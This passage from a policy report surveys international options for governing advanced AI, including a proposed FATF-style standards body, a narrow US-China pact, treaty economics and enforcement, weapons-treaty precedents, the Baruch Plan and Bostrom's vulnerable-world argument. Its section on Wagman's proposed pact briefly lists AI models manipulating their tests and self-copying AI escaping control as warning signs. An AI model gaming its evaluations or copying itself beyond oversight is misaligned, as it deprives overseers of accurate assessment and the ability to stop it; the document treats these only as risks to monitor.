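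The network also depends on what each government wants from its own institute. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* notes that the United States replaced its AI Safety Institute with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* describes a shift under President Trump from safety towards national security and strategic competition. Britain's institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the network dropped "safety" from its own name in December 2025.

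The G7 published its Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. It asks developers to test their models for serious risks, report incidents and protect model weights, among other things. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs the questionnaire in which companies describe what they do. Outsiders can compare the answers, but the OECD does not inspect the companies to check that their answers are true.

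Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, observe that texts such as the OECD's 2019 AI principles shaped expectations of AI but had limited practical effect because they created no direct legal obligation. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important forums.

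A technical standard can gain force when a law refers to it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard must prove compliance another way. The Act can apply even to companies outside the Union. The weakness so far is that Europe's standards bodies have been slow, missing their 2025 deadline for the standards that support the Act.

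The main international standards bodies are unusual because American and Chinese experts both work in them. Elsewhere, the two countries are building separate groups. In 2026 China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries. Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন* reports that all its founding members are partners in China's Belt and Road investment programme. It also cites a Reuters report that the US State Department was preparing to press its allies to choose a side.

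### A FATF for AI

Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, calls for a dedicated international body to give AI standards the leverage they lack. It would be modelled on the standards bodies for finance, aviation and shipping. A summit or a meeting of ministers could create it within months, without a treaty.

The body's members would agree on safety standards and write them into national law. The standards might ban models that pose severe biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside safety tests. They might allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop them. The body would certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not. It would leave company inspections to national regulators, but could use data from the firms that supply computing power to track compliance.

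Members would enforce the rules through trade. They could refuse AI products whose supply chains included a badly regulated country, and refuse to sell that country advanced chips, cloud computing or the best models. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan other materials for making chips. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already outlined such a system, in which a country might need to control both its imports and its exports to be certified.

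Trager thinks compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. Anyone could look up whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents, for example. But reading a law does not show whether anyone enforces it. Kenya's trouble was largely a lack of effective prosecutions, and FATF's latest round of reviews, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on how well laws work in practice. An AI body would also have to judge how well laws work in practice, with much less experience of what good enforcement looks like.

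### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group and headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, also draws on finance. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that the two countries will not soon agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI. She thinks they could still agree on a few disasters to avoid, such as losing control of an AI system that copies itself.

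They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

There is a small precedent for such a narrow agreement. In November 2024, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the two governments agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. They gave up little by agreeing, because neither wanted to delegate those decisions anyway, whereas a pause in AI development would require them to give up a great deal.

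*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, discusses whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. Wagman answers that verification does not have to be perfect, as long as cheating is detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, to make compliance the better choice.

The earlier two-state race shows how demanding that condition is. There, the damage from racing (x) and the penalty for it (p) had to add up to more than 2. If inspectors catch a cheat only with probability q, the expected penalty falls to q × p, so the condition becomes

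x + qp > 2.

With x at 0.5 and a penalty of 3, the chance of detection has to be above 50%. If the chance is 20%, the penalty has to exceed 7.5, which is two and a half times what each state gains when both hold back. Better detection reduces the punishment a pact needs, but someone must still be able to impose that punishment on the United States or China.

The two governments would also have to agree on when a warning sign had appeared. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so negotiators choosing what share counts as a warning would in effect be deciding whether to slow AI development immediately.

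### Who could exclude whom

FATF's founders included the countries whose banks handled most international payments. Control over AI is more divided. According to figures from The Korea Times, a club without the United States or China would hold about a tenth of the world's computing power, roughly half of it in the European Union. The club's leverage would come from equipment and materials that both excluded countries still need.

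A trade ban would hurt China, but it might not stop Chinese AI developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American progress so closely. They follow it partly through published research and informal exchange of ideas, which a ban would not stop.

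AI models can also cross borders more easily than dollars. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, and run it without asking the developer. In *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, Pyzyk (2026) argues that chip controls help restrict frontier models but do little to contain weaker ones, and that more efficient software makes controlling computing power less useful. So a blacklisted country could keep using a capable model it already had. Trager's plan is therefore better suited to slowing the next generation of models than to containing the current one.

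Exclusion could also penalise the wrong countries. Many poor countries have no AI regulator and few companies that train advanced models. If the body listed them for missing laws, as FATF lists countries for weak ones, they could lose access to useful technology with little gain in safety. Standards that applied only to countries with large data centres or frontier developers would avoid most of this damage.

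### Who would write the standards

The danger of capture is at least as great in AI as in banking, because companies hold most of the technical knowledge and a standards body would need their staff and data. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* argues that the largest technology firms already lobby so effectively that it amounts to capture. It also notes that companies can often agree on standards when governments cannot, so shutting them out would make some standards harder to reach.

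In June and July 2026, the heads of the three leading American AI companies published plans for governing the technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory outside tests and legal authority to block a release, which would be harder for a company to weaken from within.

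Trager's design offers some protection, because national legislatures would debate the laws and other governments would review them. A company would have to win over several countries to weaken the rules everywhere, although the American retreat on bank capital suggests that it may need only one, if that country is important enough.

Wagman's pact is vulnerable to capture at a different point, because some of its warning signs, such as how much research AI does by itself, are visible mainly inside the companies. A developer that wanted to avoid a pause could choose a measure that understated them, unless evaluators it had not picked did the measuring.

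### If a major power refuses

President Trump justified his opposition to a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Trager thinks a binding treaty on the pace of development is unlikely for now, but he expects both Washington and Beijing to join a standards body, especially if their trading partners do. He notes that American and French leaders backed FATF at the start. FATF's founders therefore included the country with the most power over dollar payments, whereas an AI body might have to begin without the country that has most of the computing power.

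If the other exporters listed the United States, the Netherlands could try to withhold chip-making machines and South Korea could try to withhold memory chips, but their companies would lose some of their best customers. The Dutch machines also contain American parts, and most of these countries rely on the United States for their defence. Washington could use all three forms of dependence to retaliate. The exporters would probably hesitate to use their strongest tool, just as FATF has hesitated to list its most powerful members.

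Market access might be easier to use. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and members of the European Union to admit only AI products that have passed safety tests and independent audits. This could influence American companies even if their government did not take part, but it would not cover models that the companies kept for their own use.

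If China refused, the club could restrict exports as the United States already does, and more countries could help close the gaps. That would slow Chinese developers, but it would also give China more reason to build its own supply chain and club.

Trager's body could at least start without one of the two powers, set common rules for its members and keep a place open for the absent power. While that power stayed out, the rules would restrain it only where it needed something the members sold or wanted to sell something to them. Wagman's pact could not start this way, because it depends on both powers agreeing to the same limits.

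## What binding treaties add

A standards body like the one Trager proposes would leave each government legally free to change its mind. A treaty removes part of that freedom, because the other parties can treat a breach as a wrong done to them. But most governments that join can later leave.

### What legal obligation changes

A government usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which shows that it approves of the text, and it must then not undermine the treaty while it decides whether to ratify. It becomes bound when it ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, and the treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified. Each step gives opponents a chance to stop the process. In 1996 President Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. The ban is still not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states and several have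 refused.

A ratified treaty's effect on domestic law depends on the country's constitution. Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly and set aside a Dutch law that conflicts with them. British courts generally cannot apply a treaty until Parliament has turned it into law. The United States falls in between. In 2008, the Supreme Court let Texas execute a Mexican citizen despite a ruling by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, because Congress had not made such rulings enforceable in American courts.

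A treaty can also help a government defend its regulations against legal challenges. When Uruguay required large health warnings on cigarette packets, the tobacco company Philip Morris brought an arbitration claim against it and lost in 2016. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* says the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty was crucial to Uruguay's defence. The paper adds that treaties provide a governing body and a permanent staff, but warns that negotiations are expensive and can produce an unworkable text.

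A state that breaks a treaty must stop the breach and repair the damage. The injured states may respond with proportionate measures that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending their own obligations towards it. But they can seldom take it to court without its consent. No government brought a claim over Chernobyl against the Soviet Union, which had not joined the treaties on liability for nuclear accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a similar lack of liability and compensation rules for cross-border AI harm.

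*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains that the default rules on leaving a treaty come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state may leave in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state normally cannot leave without the others' consent, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can release a state only if nobody foresaw the change and it radically transforms what the state still has to do.

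Most arms treaties avoid these questions by including an exit clause. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a withdrawing state must give three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this gave no one a way to reverse it. The United States lawfully left the Paris Agreement on climate change on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice.

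A long notice period for withdrawal gives the remaining members more time to prepare, but it may put off states that fear being trapped. For a treaty limiting AI, Finke suggests four months, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. That is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

### Why membership tends to stop early

Nobody can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so membership has to be worthwhile for each state. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* studies how many states would join on those terms.

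A simple version has 20 identical states. Restraint by one state lowers its own payoff by 3.5 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. If k states join the treaty and exercise restraint, each member gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 66 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 82.5 |
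| 20 | 16.5 | – | 330 |

Members of the treaty gain from cooperating only if there are at least four of them. With exactly four, none wants to leave, because the other three would then stop cooperating too, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. But a fifth state would get 4 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, so membership stops at four, and the world gets a fifth of what full cooperation would bring.

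In this model, a higher cost of restraint leads to a larger treaty. If the cost rises to 12.5, members benefit from cooperating only if at least 13 states join, and 13 will. But full cooperation would then be worth only 7.5 to each state instead of 16.5. In *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) describe a consensus among economists that fits this pattern, with stable coalitions being small except possibly when there is little to gain from cooperating. They question how far the result holds, since it came from particular worked examples.

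Penalties on outsiders change the outcome. A state that joins k others gets k + 1 − 3.5, or k − 2.5, compared with k, before any penalty, if it stays out. Any penalty above 2.5 therefore makes joining worthwhile, however many states have already joined. All 20 become members, so no state is penalized.

Trade penalties bring in outsiders only if enough members impose them. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.25 on an outsider by restricting trade. Four members can impose a penalty of only 1, which is too little, so the treaty stays at four. Eleven members can impose 2.75, which is enough to make a twelfth state join, and the rest then follow. A treaty can address this problem by taking effect only once it has enough members. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds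 of world consumption of those chemicals.

Later models are less pessimistic about how many countries will join. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (2013) reports that the basic model yields at most three signatories under standard assumptions, but that adding international trade can make the coalition much larger. It adds that a larger coalition may not cut emissions further. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) similarly finds a trade-off between narrow agreements that are demanding and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

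A government may also want a treaty to restrain its successors. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, find that this motive increases the number of signatories, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. The same motive could matter for AI, since a government that favours caution may expect to lose the next election to a party that does not.

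Real states also differ from one another. The landmine treaty attracted far more than four members partly because many of them had little use for mines and gave up almost nothing by joining. If only three or four states can develop a technology, a treaty with four members could be enough, provided it included all the states that can develop it. But the model does not establish that those states would join, and the state with the strongest lead usually has the most to lose by doing so.

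### When cheating pays

So far the model has assumed that members keep their word. A member that cheats in secret saves the 3.5 that restraint costs and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, so it gains 2.5 as long as the others carry on. As in the two-state race, the expected penalty is the chance of detection (q) times the penalty (p), so inspections and sanctions deter cheating when

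q × p > gain from cheating.

The penalty has to exceed about 2.8 if the chance of detection is 90%, 5 if it is 50%, and 25 if it is 10%. A treaty can raise the chance of detection, q, through inspections, or the penalty, p, through sanctions. It can also reduce the gain from cheating, for example by paying poorer members to switch to a safer technology.

How early a violation is detected also matters, though the formula leaves it out. If a state builds a nuclear weapon before inspectors find out, it keeps much of what it gained, and other countries may be afraid to punish it.

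### Whether treaties work in practice

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties. Its search of 24,096 records found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to be combined statistically, and they supplied 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

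Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable effect for treaties covering the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that the worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour.

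Barrett's model suggests why trade is different. A country has to join a trade treaty to get the lower tariffs, but a climate treaty limits warming for every country, including those that stay out. Trading partners can also retaliate with their own tariffs if a country breaks a trade treaty.

Hoffman and colleagues studied four design features of treaties outside trade and finance and found that only enforcement was associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, except in trade and finance, new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. They also found signs that treaties negotiated in larger forums achieved less, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

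Studies found the largest effects at signing, which is more encouraging for soft power. Hoffman's own summary, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders), reports much smaller effects from ratification and none from entry into force. He thinks treaties work mainly because the negotiations change what governments consider normal. Another possibility is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

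As that second explanation suggests, the main weakness of the evidence is that states choose which treaties to join. The Monkey Cage's *Do human rights treaties work* (2013) describes research by the political scientist Yonatan Lupu, who traced the apparent harm from human rights treaties largely to the kind of states that sign them. The finding on enforcement has the same problem, because governments may accept sanctions mainly where they expect to comply. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* argues that such questions are extremely hard to answer without experiments, and nobody can assign treaties to countries at random.

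The combined statistics also partly reflect how much data each study had, not just how well the treaty worked. To combine studies that measured different things, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). More data usually makes the standard error smaller, which raises the z-statistic. An effect of 2 gives a z of 4 if the standard error is 0.5, but a z of only 1 if the standard error is 2.

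The meaning of "enforcement" is another problem. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion as examples, but the study's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, also listed "naming and shaming", which campaigners can do without a treaty. Readers have also sometimes exaggerated the study's scope. For example, *Lessons for COP30* calls it an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly how many treaties exist in the world, not how many the researchers analysed.

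The study is good evidence that a signed treaty cannot be assumed to work, but much weaker evidence about any particular treaty. Averages for a whole field can hide a success as large as the Montreal Protocol.

### Four treaties on dangerous technologies

The four treaties below restrict technologies that can cause harm across borders, but they differ greatly in how they check compliance and punish breaches.

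| Treaty | Parties | Who checks | What a cheat or outsider faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 198 | Members report their own figures, and scientists measure the gases in the air | Trade bans on the controlled chemicals for outsiders; possible loss of trading rights and aid for members |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 191, counting North Korea | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A report to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions |
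| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Loss of voting and other rights, or referral to the UN; limits on trade in some chemicals for outsiders |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nearly 190 | Nobody | A complaint to the Security Council |

**The Montreal Protocol** has the best record, with members having phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. The Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) says industry resistance collapsed within two years of the 1985 discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and credits the treaty's design for its success. That design fits Barrett's model well, since outsiders faced a trade ban and rich members paid poorer ones to replace the chemicals. But substitutes were also becoming available, which made restraint much cheaper than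 it would be for a technology with no substitute.

Even this treaty had a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years. Scientists traced about half the increase to eastern China using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. The Chinese authorities shut illegal production sites and emissions fell, without any formal penalty on China. Detection was fairly reliable because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere and can't be hidden, but it still took about five years.

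The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids the other members to acquire them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Some of that restraint is probably due to American promises to defend allies such as Japan and Germany, rather than to the treaty.

IAEA inspectors are good at tracking the nuclear material that a country declares, but they cannot punish violations. In June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had breached its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in, so force replaced the treaty's own procedure for handling breaches. Iran responded by suspending cooperation, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

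**The Chemical Weapons Convention** has the strongest inspection powers of the four. By July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice, but no state did so in the convention's first 28 years.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators later found that its forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine. Russia ended the joint UN–OPCW investigation in 2017 by vetoing its renewal, and the convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Syria was caught repeatedly, but detection deters little when the penalty is close to zero. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence agencies accused Russia of widespread use of chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine. Russia denies this.

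**The Biological Weapons Convention** has no inspectors and no reliable penalty for violations. The Soviet Union helped launch it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States left the talks in 2001. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, points to worries about biotechnology companies' secrets and American biodefence research as reasons. Biological weapons would also have been harder to inspect for than chemical weapons, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe and destroy it within hours. In 2022 Russia used the complaint procedure to accuse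 the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

Enforcement in the last three cases depends on other institutions, above all the Security Council, where any of five countries can block action. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds the same weakness in many international bodies. The Montreal Protocol avoided this weakness by letting members restrict trade themselves. Treaty inspectors, unlike campaigners, have a legal right to enter a site, but a country that has a veto, or an ally with one, is much less likely to be punished for what they find.

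### What existing law already requires

States have some duties even without a treaty. Customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law, normally binds every state. A state that consistently objected to a rule while it was forming may be exempt from it.

One such rule is the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. Its best-known early statement came in 1941, after fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, had damaged farms in the United States. An arbitration tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used to cause serious injury of this kind. After Chernobyl, governments spelled the duty out further. The Rio Declaration of 1992 called on states to notify and consult countries that a hazardous activity might affect, according to a legal history published by the United Nations.

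The duty requires due diligence, meaning reasonable care. A government may break it by failing to regulate, inspect or warn, but an accident alone does not break it. The care required increases with the danger. A resolution by the Institut de Droit International (2025), a private association of international lawyers, includes a "low probability of disastrous impacts" in its definition of risk. The resolution covers only the environment beyond national borders, such as the high seas, but the definition would fit many fears about advanced technology.

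In July 2025 the ICJ applied the duty to climate change. Law students from Pacific islands had started the campaign for an opinion, and Vanuatu took it to the UN General Assembly, which requested the opinion. The judges found unanimously that states must prevent significant harm to the climate and that they owe this duty to the international community as a whole, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains. The court rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their obligations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). A country that leaves the Paris Agreement therefore still has duties under customary law, as UNRIC's *Climate* also notes.

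Two other parts of the opinion matter for technology. States cannot use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for doing nothing, and their duty includes regulating private companies, as Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* notes. But JusticeInfo's *Climate justice* (2025) points out that the opinion is not itself binding, although it opens the way to claims for compensation.

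Neither the court nor any treaty has said that this duty covers AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Under the precautionary principle, states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. Treaties now apply this principle to public health and biotechnology as well as the environment.
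2. The human right to life obliges states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
3. The threat need not be immediate. The UN Human Rights Committee has considered danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead.
4. A state can be responsible for harm to people abroad if the activity that caused it took place on its territory.

The first step is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule of international law. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate" risk before a state must protect a particular person. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, so its effect on them depends on what their governments do.

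The argument is weakest against the two countries that matter most. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting the right to life. The United States has ratified it but maintains that it does not apply outside American territory. The customary duty to prevent harm avoids both problems, and states cannot escape it by staying out of a treaty. But that duty developed mainly around pollution, and governments still disagree about whether it covers harm done through computer networks.

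If it does, it could require a government to warn others when it learns of a danger such as the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found. It would not specify how much testing counts as reasonable care or which models are too dangerous to build. States would need a treaty, or at least agreed standards, to settle those questions. Other states also could not easily take the matter to court, because neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

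### The first AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Eleven non-member states helped to negotiate it, including the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty covers the whole life of an AI system and requires governments to ensure that AI does not undermine democratic institutions.

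The main rules of the Council of Europe's AI treaty apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government can either apply these rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The European Union will apply the treaty to companies mainly through its existing AI Act, so ratifying it has probably changed little for them.

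The treaty's exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. National defence falls outside the treaty, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally to build the next one, with few restrictions from the treaty. Druzin and colleagues add that the text does not specifically address the risk of human extinction.

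The treaty is not yet in force. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but the Dutch Treaty Database lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. The Union is not a Council member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are.

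Once in force, the treaty would require each party to report its actions to a conference of all the parties. The conference could discuss problems and make recommendations, but it would have no inspectors and could not impose penalties. The United States signed the treaty in September 2024 under President Biden but has not ratified it.

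## The case for and against a global government

A global government could, using force if necessary, bind states that refuse to join treaties or later leave them. In the earlier example of 20 identical states, it would bring five times the total benefit of a voluntary treaty.

The UN Security Council already has a little of this power, because its decisions bind all UN members. In 2004, it ordered every state to take measures to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the veto shields the council's five permanent members. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, American officials proposed removing that protection for nuclear violations.

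### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints his speech. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would:

- own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, including all plants that made bomb material in dangerous quantities;
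- license and inspect safer work, such as research reactors;
- have the sole right to study atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise a secret weapons programme.

International ownership would have made verification much simpler. When countries run their own plants, inspectors have to work out what each one is for. Had the Authority been the only body allowed to run dangerous plants, finding any other plant of that kind would have been enough to prove a violation.

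Baruch also wanted violators punished swiftly, because he estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he had added the sanctions and the ban on vetoes to an earlier American proposal. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

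The two powers disagreed about who should take the first risk. The United States would scrap its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. Even after scrapping their bombs, the Americans would have known how to build more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether Moscow was building a bomb in secret.

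The commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, so the plan went no further. The vote suggests why Moscow wanted to keep its veto. Without one, it could expect to be just as badly outnumbered in votes on punishment.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes the talks as a debate in name only, in which neither side would move. Soviet papers show slightly more movement. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes how Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies that November, though within the Security Council system. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko later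 said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They add that the American administration had lost hope in international control by mid-1946. Still, the only country with the bomb had officially proposed giving up its monopoly, which is more than most sceptics of world government would have predicted.

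In his 1947 appeal to the United Nations, which Hughes quotes, Albert Einstein argued that countries would never fully agree on controlling atomic energy until they changed their idea of national sovereignty. He wanted a supranational authority with enough legislative and executive power to keep the peace. His proposals included putting the Security Council under the General Assembly and having people elect the Assembly's members directly.

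### Agencies that can inspect and punish

In 2007, the American sociologist James Hughes revived Einstein's appeal for global government and applied it to engineered organisms, self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence. He first argues that these technologies could cause a catastrophe so large that even a small chance of it justifies drastic action, and then rules out the alternatives to global government.

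The first is to give up the technologies, as the computer scientist Bill Joy urged in 2000. Hughes thinks countries will refuse because the same research produces medicines and energy, and because they need it to defend themselves against anyone who cheats. He welcomes professional codes and national export controls, but only as ways to gain time. Ordinary treaties are not enough because governments and companies will not open their laboratories to inspectors. Even at the end of the Cold War, he notes, neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections of nuclear sites "anytime, anywhere".

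Hughes therefore wants international agencies with the power to monitor laboratories and respond to violations with anything from economic sanctions to military force. He wants them in place before a disaster. The agencies would govern only dangerous technologies, which makes them less than a world state, but they would need to overpower any government that resisted.

Hughes's weakest step is to infer from the failure of treaties that stronger agencies would work. He concedes that inspectors can be deceived and that biological laboratories are small enough to hide. He also expected the idea of a "facility" to be irrelevant to AI, so monitors would have to search the world's computer networks. That prediction looks wrong for frontier models, which developers train in huge data centres, but it is closer to the truth for models that anyone can download.

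### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His argument has five steps:

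1. If research continues, people will eventually find whatever dangerous technologies are possible, and nobody can un-invent them.
2. At least one of those technologies may make devastation extremely likely under present conditions. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.
3. Under present conditions, states cannot reliably stop every individual, no authority can reliably stop states, and some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
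4. Halting research, changing people's motives and restricting materials would each help with some dangers but not all.
5. General protection therefore requires both extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance above them.

The kind of danger determines which of the two matters more.

| Danger | Example | What would contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs | Near-perfect policing in every country, with global pressure on any that refuse |
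| Powerful states gain by striking first | A weapon that destroys an enemy's ability to retaliate | An authority that can restrain states |
| Many people each gain by doing a little harm | Much worse global warming | An authority that makes every state regulate |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A bomb test that ignites the atmosphere, which Manhattan Project scientists had to rule out | Caution by the first user and everyone who follows |

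The policing would have to stop almost every attacker. As a rough calculation, suppose one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. In a world of eight billion people, that is 8,000 attackers. If police stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checking the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

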